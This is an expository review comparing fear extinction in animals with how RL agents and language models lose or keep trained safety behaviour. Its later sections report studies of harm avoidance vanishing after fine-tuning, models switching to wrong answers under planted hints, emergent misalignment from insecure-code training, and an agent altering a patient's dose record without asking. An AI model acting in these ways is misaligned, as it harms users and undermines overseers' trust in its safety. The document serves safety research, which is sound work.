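Learning and extinction can differ in speed if the learner has one learning rate for trials with the outcome and another for trials without it. Suppose two cues both reach a strength of 0.9 and then appear six times without shock. If the learning rate for trials without shock is 0.3 for the first cue, its strength falls to 0.9 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.11. If the rate is 0.1 for the second cue, its strength falls only to 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.48. These results don't depend on how many pairings each cue needed to reach 0.9.

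### Snakes, spiders and baby faces

Some fears may resist extinction more than others. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that evolution has produced a "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala that responds automatically to ancient dangers and is hard to control by thought. On this view, if people receive shocks while seeing pictures of a snake and a flower, their fear of the snake should outlast their fear of the flower once the shocks stop.

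Åhs and colleagues (2018) reviewed 23 studies that tested this claim by measuring skin conductance in response to pictures of snakes and spiders. Only 10 of the 27 tests in their main table were significant, and the reviewers concluded that the effect does not replicate well. Del Giudice objects in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results ignores how small the studies were. He estimates that a typical study, with 54 people, had only a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect, and that a reliable test would need 100 to 230 people.

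If each test had a 36% chance of detecting a real effect, which is within that range, about 10 of the 27 tests would give significant results. That is what the review found, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished, but Del Giudice concludes from the pattern of p-values that selective reporting cannot explain all the positive results. He also finds that the effect is probably much smaller than it first seemed. Leaving out the studies by Öhman's group reduced his estimate by about two thirds. He considers the effect too weak to explain why people develop phobias.

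Ancient danger may not explain the effect, either. In *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*, Stussi reanalysed four experiments with 247 people. The experiments paired shocks with threatening pictures (angry faces or snakes), pleasant ones (baby faces, happy faces or erotic images) and neutral ones. Fear of both the threatening and the pleasant pictures resisted extinction more than fear of the neutral ones. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for the presence and absence of a shock. People seemed to learn from shocks at similar rates whatever the picture, but they learned more slowly from the absence of a shock when the picture was threatening or pleasant.

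Stussi proposes that fear lasts longer when the cue matters to the person, whether the cue is good or bad. This fits the results better than the idea of a fear system reserved for ancient threats. But those results came from the experiments that first suggested Stussi's explanation, so another laboratory still needs to test it on new participants.

### Why might persistence help an animal survive?

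The usual evolutionary argument is that it is better to be safe than sorry. Suppose a rat loses one unit of feeding if it freezes at a harmless tone, but loses 100 if it ignores a tone that does signal danger. If p is the probability of danger, freezing is the better choice when 100 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/101 (about 1%). Now suppose another tone has signalled food, checking the tray uses one unit, and the food is worth five. Checking is worthwhile only while the probability of food is above 20%.

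A simple estimate of the probability that a tone's outcome will follow it is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of outcomes and n the number of trials. If each tone has come with its outcome on all of its first ten trials, then after k more trials without the outcome, the estimate for both tones is 11/(12 + k). It falls below 20% after 44 of these trials, when the rat should stop checking for food, but falls below 1/101 only after 1,100, when the rat should stop freezing. The rat has learned equally fast about both tones, and its behavior differs only because the consequences of a mistake differ.

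If this argument is right, persistence should depend on what is at stake. A starving animal should go on checking for food almost as long as a frightened one goes on freezing, and a mild shock should produce a less persistent response than a severe one. Van der Schaaf and colleagues predicted instead that caution should make people slower to revise their beliefs about danger, but their extinction results did not support this. The results do not rule out a lower threshold for action, however, because volunteers risked nothing by rating a shape as harmless.

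Real rats stop freezing after a few dozen tones, not 1,100. This is consistent with the argument if the rat infers that its situation has changed, as latent-cause models propose. Fear should then return whenever there is good evidence that the old situation is back, since being wrong about that would also be harmful.

Anselme and Güntürkün explain relapse more broadly, as a way of searching a changeable world. Spontaneous recovery would make sense for hummingbirds and bumblebees, which remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their return to let it refill with nectar. Finding one piece of food often means that there is more nearby, which could explain reinstatement. Persistence after partial reinforcement suits a predator such as the leopard, which succeeds in only 14% to 38% of its hunts and would starve if a few failures made it give up. For threats, the same flexibility lets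 an animal return to a useful place when a predator leaves and become watchful again when there are signs of danger.

If this account is right, relapse should be common in learning about both food and threats, and it is. Repeated failure should also make an animal try less, and in rats spontaneous recovery does weaken with each further round of extinction. But Anselme and Güntürkün devised the account to explain known effects, and some of their parallels are loose. They accept that renewal in the wild only roughly matches the laboratory effect, because a change such as the arrival of a predator matters in itself, unlike a change of chamber. A stricter test would compare foods that replenish at different speeds, or dangers that return at different intervals. If relapse is a form of search, the learned response should recover sooner when the food or danger usually comes back sooner.

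## How does avoiding danger affect the memory of it?

An animal that always escapes before a danger is due cannot find out that the danger has gone, so avoidance can preserve a fear long after it stops being useful. The rats that Ader and colleagues shocked once in a dark box, for example, could learn that the box was now safe only by going back in. Some artificial agents have the opposite problem. Once they learn to avoid a disaster, they stop collecting experience of it, and further training can then make them forget the danger and repeat the mistake.

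### Dogs that kept jumping

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) trained dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A buzzer sounded, and a very strong shock followed unless the dog had jumped to the other side. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters turned the shock off permanently. Over the next 200 trials, the dogs kept jumping when the buzzer sounded, and they tended to jump sooner as the trials went on.

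The experimenters tried two ways to stop the dogs from jumping. On some trials they blocked the far side with a sheet of glass, so the dog had to stay where it was and find out that no shock came. They also tried shocking the dogs for jumping. Neither method was reliable alone, but the combination stopped most of the dogs. Solomon (1964) wrote that if the punishment is the same event the animal learned to avoid, the response usually becomes stronger before it weakens, and sometimes it never weakens. He describes an experiment by Carlsmith in which rats that had learned to run from a shock gave up running sooner when they were punished for it with a loud horn than with another shock.

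These dogs also learned quickly. According to Solomon, many dogs needed only 5 to 15 training trials to start avoiding reliably by jumping, whereas dogs that had to lift a forepaw needed roughly 200 to 600. Jumping was also slower to extinguish, so fast learning and slow extinction occurred together. Since both kinds of training used shock, the difference lay in the response the dogs had to make.

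The dogs' persistence was a problem for the leading theory of the time. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer had proposed that an animal first learns to fear the buzzer and then learns to jump because jumping relieves the fear. If so, the fear should extinguish after the buzzer has sounded many times without a shock, and the jumping should stop. The review *Avoidance learning* treats the dogs' behavior as some of the first evidence that animals can keep avoiding danger without fear.

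Another possibility is that the fear never had a proper chance to extinguish. The dogs jumped before the shock was due, so they experienced the buzzer, a jump and no shock, as in training. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows why this might teach them nothing. Suppose the buzzer has a strength of 0.9, and the jump, which has always prevented the shock, has a strength of −0.9. Together they predict 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. No shock comes, so the prediction error is 0 and the buzzer keeps its strength. If the dog stays put, the prediction is 0.9 and no shock comes, so the error is −0.9 and the fear can start to fall.

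### Protection from extinction in people

*Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested this idea in people. Participants learned that certain cues came before an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. The researchers then repeatedly presented one of the cues without shock. During this phase, the experimental group could press the button but the control group could not.

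In the final test, nobody could press the button. The control group showed normal extinction in both their expectation of a shock and their skin conductance. The experimental group still expected the shock and responded strongly, although the cue had been harmless for them too. Lovibond and colleagues call this protection from extinction, and compare it to a patient in exposure therapy who does something to feel safe and then credits that action when nothing bad happens.

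The effect seems to depend on how completely the action rules out the harm. Earlier evidence on such safety behaviours was inconsistent, so *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared actions that made the threat impossible with actions that only reduced it. In both experiments, making the threat impossible prevented extinction. The calculation above predicts this, because the absence of harm is not surprising when the action fully explains it.

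Avoidance can also outlast fear. Some ways of avoiding danger take almost no effort, such as clicking a button in an experiment or carrying anxiety pills in everyday life. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* reports that such avoidance persisted even after the fear was extinguished. This can be rational, because a precaution that takes almost no effort can be worth taking even if the chance of harm is tiny.

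The review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* distinguishes two reasons why an animal may keep avoiding after extinction. If both fear and avoidance persist, the animal has probably had too few chances to learn that the cue is safe. If the fear has gone but the avoidance remains, the avoidance may have become a habit that depends on different brain circuits. An experimenter who measures only avoidance cannot tell which has happened.

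### How far the protection goes in rats

In many recent experiments, a rat avoids shock by stepping onto a platform when it hears a tone. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained this way for 8 days with rats trained for 20 days. The researchers then blocked the platform and played the tone without shock for four days. The two groups froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training lost their fear more slowly and were still freezing more on the last day.

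Those rats had practised avoiding for longer, but they had also had more training overall. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* separated these two factors by pairing each rat that could avoid the shock with one that could not, whose shocks depended on what the first rat did. In three experiments, fear of the tone extinguished to a similar degree in both groups, even in the two experiments where the platform was available during extinction. So a history of avoidance does not necessarily make fear harder to extinguish. This result doesn't directly contradict the human findings, because a rat on the platform still hears the tone end without a shock and may not attribute the absence of shock entirely to the platform.

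Missing information does not fully explain why avoidance persists either. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes Wistar-Kyoto rats, an anxious strain that avoids shock almost perfectly and so has little chance to notice when the experimenter turns it off. During extinction, these rats avoided less by the end of a session, so they had evidently noticed something, but they avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Housing them in pairs made them stop sooner within each session but did not change that first response. The return of avoidance between sessions looks much like spontaneous recovery, which can be explained without avoidance.

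Avoidance eventually fades, at least in some experiments. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes one in which rodents first received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened an escape route and turned off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials, the animals nevertheless escaped faster and faster. But after 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. A learning model with a small penalty for escaping shows the same rise and slow decline in avoidance.

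### The sampling argument

A learner without fear can make a similar error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They suggest that people and organisations can appear to dislike risk or change because of how they gather experience.

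Suppose option A always gives a reward of 5, while option B gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 6. A learner knows what A gives, tries B once, and from then on chooses whichever has the higher average so far. Half of all learners get 0 from B and switch to A for good. They keep believing that B is worth 0 because they never see another result from it.

The other half get 12 and overestimate B, which makes them try it again. One learner in eight gets 12, 0 and 0, an average of 4, and gives up as well. Within three tries, five learners in eight have abandoned the better option, each with an estimate that is too low. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell makes the general point that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He shows that sampling an option less when it seems worse is enough to cause this bias, even without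 complete avoidance.

The remedy is to try the bad option again occasionally, but that is expensive when the danger may be real.

This argument assumes that a belief stays the same without new evidence, which is reasonable for a rat but not for some artificial learners.

### Agents that forget what they avoid

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, or state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each available action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new experiences replace the oldest ones.

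*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) showed how such an agent can unlearn a danger by avoiding it. Early in training the agent has many disasters, so the buffer contains plenty of examples. As it improves, safe experiences push them out. The network then trains only on safe states, and its estimates for dangerous ones can drift until the agent tries them again. A larger penalty for disaster does not help, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the disaster. Keeping every experience helps only for a while, because disasters become a vanishing share of the total.

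A very simple game demonstrates this. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by about 0.01 each turn. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is highest near the right edge, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the game ends. The correct policy is to move right below some point and left above it. The DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off again. In a second classic task, balancing a pole on a cart, DQNs settled into a constant rate of failure, though a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

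### Intrinsic fear

The solution that Lipton and colleagues proposed gives the agent a separate memory of danger. It works in four steps.

1. The designer says which outcomes count as catastrophes, such as falling off the hill. The agent only has to recognise one after it has happened.
2. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is called the fear radius. Other states go into a safe buffer.
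3. A second network, the fear model, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of its training examples always come from the danger buffer, however rare catastrophes have become.
4. When the agent updates its values, it subtracts a penalty for entering a state that the fear model considers dangerous.

The value that the agent learns towards is

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. F(s′) is the fear model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a catastrophe is near, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, λ was 40. If the fear model gave a state near the edge a probability of 0.5, the penalty was 20, while the reward for a turn was never more than 1.

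On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 games. In pole balancing, some runs with a short fear radius still failed often because the fear model detected danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to correct. The researchers therefore set the radius to 20 to give an earlier warning. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN, but this did not help.

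The results on three Atari games were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, the fearful agent scored higher and lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, the fearful agent learned to get its chicken across the road, while the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed. In *Seaquest*, the fearful agent scored higher but died about as often, so it may have traded lives for points. These are early experiments, and the two toy tasks used networks with a single layer of 128 hidden units.

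Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters danger states with a probability of at most ε, the fearful agent's best policy loses at most λ × ε in average reward. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ at 40, it could be as much as 0.4. When the fear is strong, the loss is therefore guaranteed to be small only if a good policy almost never needs to go near the danger.

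The method could also produce an outdated fear like the one seen in Solomon's dogs. Suppose a state makes up 10% of the danger buffer, and the danger then disappears. If the agent avoids the state, and it makes up only 1% of the safe buffer, an ideal fear model will rate it at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. If the agent visits it freely, and it makes up 10% of the safe buffer, the rating falls to 0.5. Avoidance would therefore keep the fear from being corrected, and even many safe visits would not remove it. The experiments did not test this, because the dangers in the games never went away.

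### Later fear-inspired agents

Intrinsic fear requires the agent to experience some catastrophes first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent about a danger it had not yet met, as a parent warns a child. The agent had to find a goal in a simulated street scene while staying on the pavement. Leaving the pavement ended the episode but brought no penalty, so the agent had no direct signal that leaving was bad.

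The warning consisted of 38 short image sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. A network with its own memory store learned to recognise the dangerous kind. The agent trained in episodes of up to 150 steps and received a penalty whenever its last few steps resembled a dangerous sequence closely enough. The researchers varied the threshold for this penalty from a faint resemblance to a close match. They also tested a version that penalised resemblance to single dangerous images instead of sequences.

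| Agent | Average episode length (steps) | Average reward from the task |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

With a low or middle threshold, the agents survived somewhat longer than the agent without fear, but they reached the goal very rarely, if at all. An earlier method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues say their agent can solve such environments, but these figures do not support that claim. An agent that stood still would survive all 150 steps, so longer survival alone is weak evidence of useful caution.

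The agent that feared single images did worst because it received a small penalty almost all the time, which made ending the episode quickly the best way to reduce the total penalty. A fear signal that never switches off can therefore drive an agent towards the outcome it was meant to prevent. The researchers compare the low-threshold agents to people with generalised anxiety disorder, who may treat too many features of a situation as threatening. The comparison is loose, since the middle threshold produced only slightly longer survival than the low one and the results varied considerably across the five runs.

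*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes something closer to a phobia. A simulated robot plans routes through a grid to find food and learns extra penalties for places where it has had bad experiences. When these penalties outweigh everything else in its local choices, the robot takes long detours even though it can see the whole map and a safe, shorter route exists. More information about the layout does not stop the avoidance, because the error is in the penalty the robot assigns to a place.

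Howard also gives a small example of how fear can trap an agent. A robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. From square A, the choices are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to B, the square at 0.3. From B, the choices are 0.4, 0.4 and A at 0.1, so it moves back to A and repeats the loop forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop. But Howard argues that such patches fix symptoms rather than causes, and proposes using evolutionary search to generate test worlds that expose deeper faults in the design.

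### Why one learner remembers and another forgets

The robot with a phobia and the DQN that falls off the hill both avoid a danger, but only the robot keeps its memory of it. Whether the memory lasts depends on what happens to it while the agent learns about other things.

If an agent stores a separate number for each state in a table, that number changes only when the agent visits the state or deliberately updates it. Lipton and colleagues note that such an agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training on one state can change its estimate for another. Suppose a network estimates the value of a place on the hill by adding a weight of 1 if the place is high up and a weight of −11 if it is at the edge. The edge is high up, so its value is 1 − 11 = −10. The agent avoids the edge but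 finds other high places more rewarding than estimated, so training raises the weight for height to 12. The estimated value of the edge is now 12 − 11 = 1, which makes it look worth visiting even though nothing new has happened there.

Animals are more like the table in this respect. Gale and colleagues' rats still feared a tone 16 months after training, and the many things they learned in the meantime had not overwritten the fear. Brains change their connections all the time, so they must have some protection against overwriting. Part of that protection may come from storing memories partly in different cells and tying later lessons to their context.

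A network can forget an old lesson if it continues training without the old examples, as can happen when developers retrain a language model. It may keep the lesson if old examples stay in the training data, or if the new data do not change the weights the lesson depends on. A network whose training has stopped keeps its weights, so it does not forget.

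## What happens to an AI model's harm avoidance when it is trained again?

Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In experiments from 2026, some models kept about five sixths of what safety training had added, while others lost almost all of it. A network that no longer produces a behaviour can keep the internal structure behind it and relearn the behaviour quickly, just as a rat that no longer freezes may still have its fear memory.

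Most earlier research studied chatbots and counted a model as safe if it refused harmful requests. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made these chatbots less safe, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data.

### Safety first or helpfulness first?

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the danger in these tasks comes from reasonable requests that an agent handles carelessly. In one of the 144 simulated tasks, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and changed the patient's record. Another language model graded this 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness.

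Plaut used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all with weights that anyone can download. Their developers had already given them safety training, yet one grader scored them only about 1.4 to 1.7 for safety on these tasks. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. Because the models had little safe behaviour to lose, Plaut first had to train them to act more safely. After this training, Qwen asked the user for the missing dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

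The training method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of attempts at the same task. It makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring attempt, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Plaut trained some copies of each model on safety and then helpfulness, some in the reverse order, and some on only one of the two. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing. Different graders scored the training and the test, so a model could not do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

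Plaut measured the persistence of safety as

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only),

where "both" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose that a model scores 1.5 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after both. The persistence is (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 0.84. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. The persistence of helpfulness is the mirror image, with the two kinds of training and the two scores swapped.

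The table shows the results for a weaker penalty on moving away from the starting model and then for a stronger one.

| Model | Safety gains kept | Helpfulness gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93%, 89% | −10%, −21% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79%, 64% | 24%, 27% |
| Phi 4 14B | 76%, 78% | 40%, 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88%, 105% | −12%, 1% |
| Average | 84%, 84% | 11%, 4% |

A figure above 100% means the second round of training improved the first skill, and a figure below zero means the model ended up worse at the first skill than if it had trained only on the second skill. Most of these values are probably noise.

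Safety training prevailed whether it came first or second. This differs from the pattern in fear experiments, where the first lesson usually carries over better to new situations, and it suggests that the safety training was simply stronger. Plaut accepts that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective in general. That would explain both columns of the table, since weak helpfulness training would not undo earlier safety gains and would produce few gains to preserve when it came first. The models also scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness before any of this training, so helpfulness training alone had little room to raise their scores.

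Plaut argues against attributing the result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the second round, this penalty held the model close to its newly safe version, but the same penalty applied in the first round, when safety training changed the models a great deal. The penalty also cannot explain why safety lasted and helpfulness did not.

It is less clear what persisted. Across all the kinds of training, the more safety a model gained, the more helpfulness it lost (R² = 0.77). The training data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by looking up missing information before acting, but none of the models learned to do this consistently. The lasting change may therefore have been a general reluctance to act rather than good judgement about danger. Plaut tested only one training method and one set of tasks, on models well behind the best available, and does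 not explain what happened inside them.

### Safety that harmless training removed

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found almost the opposite. The researchers removed the tendency to refuse from Llama 3 8B, then trained it to avoid harmful answers using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes detected harmful content while the model was writing, and training pushed the activity towards what the probes classified as harmless.

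This worked well at first. The researchers then fine-tuned four of these models, along with the original Llama, on the same ordinary conversations, and graded their answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. All four lost their safety. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. The version without refusals had scored 0.76 before any probe training, so almost none of the improvement remained. The original Llama, which still had its developer's safety training, barely changed, going from 0.11 to 0.12.

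The researchers suggest that the probe training changed the weights only slightly and that further fine-tuning overrode this change. They did not test this, and it cannot be the whole explanation. Plaut's safety training also used an adapter, a compact set of adjustments added to the existing weights, and most of its effect lasted. The second round of training may matter more, since Plaut's penalized moving away from the safe model and ordinary fine-tuning on conversations does not.

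The way a model avoids harm may also affect whether its safe behaviour survives further training. At the stage the researchers selected for testing, the probe-trained models refused outright in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. More often they treated the request as harmless, gave an answer with no usable content, or produced broken text. One model answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Fine-tuning on clear, complete conversations might correct these evasions and bring back harmful answers. A model that had learned to decline clearly would have fewer such flaws to correct. This is also untested, but researchers could check it by fine-tuning models that are equally safe in different ways and comparing the results.

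### Comparing relapse with an untreated model

A behaviour can become more common after fine-tuning even in a model that was never treated for it. Animal researchers handle a similar problem with control groups, such as the rats that spent the same time in the chamber but heard no tones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) made this kind of comparison for language models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

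Gupta and colleagues studied the tendency to follow misleading hints. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches the model to answer the same way with and without the hint. They applied four versions of this training to two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all four reduced hint-following. They then fine-tuned the treated models and the untreated originals on the same harmless instructions.

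Their basic measure is the share of the improvement that the model loses:

relapse = (treated after − treated before) / (untreated before − treated before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the harmless fine-tuning. The adjusted version also subtracts the untreated model's own change from the top line.

Suppose the untreated model follows 50% of misleading hints and the treated model follows 25%. After fine-tuning, they follow 57% and 33%. The treated model rose by 8 points, so the basic relapse is 8/25, or 32%. The untreated model also rose by 7 points, so the adjusted relapse is (8 − 7)/25, or 4%. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points to 24, so 96% of the treatment's advantage remains.

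The real results on Gemma followed this pattern. By the basic measure, the four treatments lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. After the adjustment, none of the losses could be distinguished from random variation between training runs. On Llama, the largest adjusted loss was 16%, with a margin of error that included zero. The margins were wide, so a moderate relapse could have gone unnoticed.

Subtraction also works only if a rise of 7 points means the same thing at every starting level. In the example, the odds that the untreated model follows a hint rise from 1 to about 1.33, an increase of a third. The treated model's odds rise from 0.33 to 0.49, an increase of almost half. By that measure, the treated model's relapse was larger than the untreated model's change. Switching to a scale based on odds also changed which of the Llama treatments seemed to relapse most.

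Plaut's formula already contains a similar control. Its baseline is a model that had only the helpfulness training, so effects that this training has on every model do not count as a loss of safety. The probe experiment's comparison with the original Llama is less suitable, because that model differed from the probe-trained models in its whole history of safety training. The best comparison would be the version without refusals, fine-tuned on the same conversations. Using it would hardly change the conclusion here, because the probe-trained models ended up at least as harmful as that version was at the start.

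The low adjusted figures are about following hints rather than causing harm, so they provide little evidence about how long harm avoidance lasts. But they show that an experimenter who retrains only the treated model can mistake a general change for a relapse.

### Suppressed or erased?

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning can stop a network from producing something long before it destroys the knowledge behind it. They worked mainly with an artificial language whose grammar builds sentences in levels, roughly as English builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. In the main experiment, the grammar had six interchangeable ways to express each symbol. They trained a small network on sentences that used all six, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three. The new data left out the other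 three but did not penalise them.

At first, about half of the expressions in the network's own sentences came from the deleted set. This share quickly fell almost to zero during fine-tuning. To find out what remained inside the network, the researchers replaced a kept expression in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. The activity stayed nearly identical long after the network had stopped producing the deleted expressions. The network could also still use these expressions to predict what came next when they appeared in a sentence. These abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

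The two kinds of forgetting seem to have different causes. Suppression comes from a steady push, because the new data consistently favour the kept expressions. The later loss comes from noise. Each batch of training examples moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and these random movements accumulate. If each step has size η (the learning rate), a steady push moves a weight by about η × t after t steps, while random movements take it only about η × √t from where it began. To move a weight by a distance D therefore takes

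- D/η steps with a steady push, and
- (D/η)² steps with random movements.

If D is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.01, the steady push needs 100 steps and the random movements need 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these figures to 200 and 40,000. Luo and colleagues found this difference when they trained at three learning rates. The time until suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until internal loss was inversely proportional to its square.

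They also tested the noise explanation by no longer training the network to push down options that were already unlikely enough. The network then still produced a few deleted expressions, but it lost its internal representation of them on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause of the loss. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the loss and could prevent it, without affecting the initial suppression. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, could make the loss happen sooner.

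The researchers then trained a network on passages that mixed English and French sentences, and fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to represent French sentences began to decline only after that step. When the researchers put French back into the training data before this decline, the network recovered French immediately. When they waited until the decline had begun, it relearned French much less readily. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results. In larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers found the same delay between the change in output and the decline in representation only in some cases.

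Relearning was a more informative test in the bilingual network than it is in rats, which can relearn a fear slowly even when the original memory survives. In the network, relearning slowed at about the time the internal representation declined, so two independent measures agreed. Unlike with rats, experimenters can also copy a network at any stage and run a different test on each copy.

If the same holds for safety behaviour, harm avoidance that disappears after a short round of fine-tuning may be easy to restore. But safety training may also stop a model from doing something harmful while leaving the ability almost intact, so that a little more training could bring the harmful behaviour back. Luo and colleagues did not test harm avoidance, however, and their fine-tuning data left out part of what the network had learned without adding anything new. Reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning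 on data that teach the model something new, may have a different effect.

The experiments on misleading hints also found suppression. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (parts of a network that pass information between words) that carry a hint's influence to the answer. Gupta and colleagues examined the errors that hints still caused after consistency training and reset these heads to the activity they had without the hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, whereas resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Hints were therefore still acting through the same heads in most cases where the training had failed. The test cannot show whether those heads could also still carry a hint's influence on questions where the training had worked.

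The treatment's success also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods prevented less than a tenth of the hint-following they were supposed to remove. This resembles the renewal of an extinguished fear. Placing the training hints in four positions made one of the methods work on hints at the end too, much as extinction in several chambers can reduce renewal. On Llama, however, the change halved that method's effect on hints at the beginning.

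After the probe training, newly fitted probes could distinguish harmful from harmless text about as well as before. That doesn't mean a harmful disposition had survived, because a model that avoids harm also needs to represent it.

### Making a trained change last

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave models a bad habit, suppressed it, and measured how much returned after more training. One habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to the wrong answer. The other was a broader habit called emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure computer code had made the model give harmful answers to all sorts of unrelated questions.

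He and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing these habits. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In the version of reinforcement learning they used, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score better than the others. The researchers suspected that after either method, a model that had already begun a bad answer might carry on with it, because earlier work had found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

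The researchers' own method, PEARL, starts some of the training partway through a mistake. They collected bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, had the model continue from there, and rewarded it if it recovered. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering, because once the model has mostly stopped making the mistake, it rarely has one to recover from.

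The table shows cheating results for the model GPT-OSS-20B. Each figure is the share of questions on which the hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one.

| Method of suppression | Immediately afterwards | After harmless training | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
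| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The rate was 70.3% before suppression, so all three methods worked well at first. Harmless training on worked examples of reasoning then roughly doubled the reduced rate for each method. Some of this rise may be the kind of general change that Gupta and colleagues found, since harmless fine-tuning also made their untreated models follow hints more often.

PEARL had a larger advantage with the broad habit. Before suppression, 29.5% of the model's answers were harmful. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.8%, but the rate rose to 14.8% after the model was trained on 18,000 new examples of insecure code. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. With PEARL, it began at 1.0% and stayed below 2%. Harmless training made little difference to the broad habit, whichever method the researchers had used to suppress it.

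In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the effects of supervised fine-tuning lasted better than those of PEARL when the model was trained on 2,000 new examples of cheating, perhaps because the researchers could aim the good examples directly at the hints. A low rate of cheating can be misleading, because a model can stop giving the planted answer without going back to the right one. In Qwen3-4B, an unlearning method, which trains the model away from its bad answers, reduced cheating to 0.6%. The model still answered 39.5% of questions correctly without hints, but only 0.7% with them.

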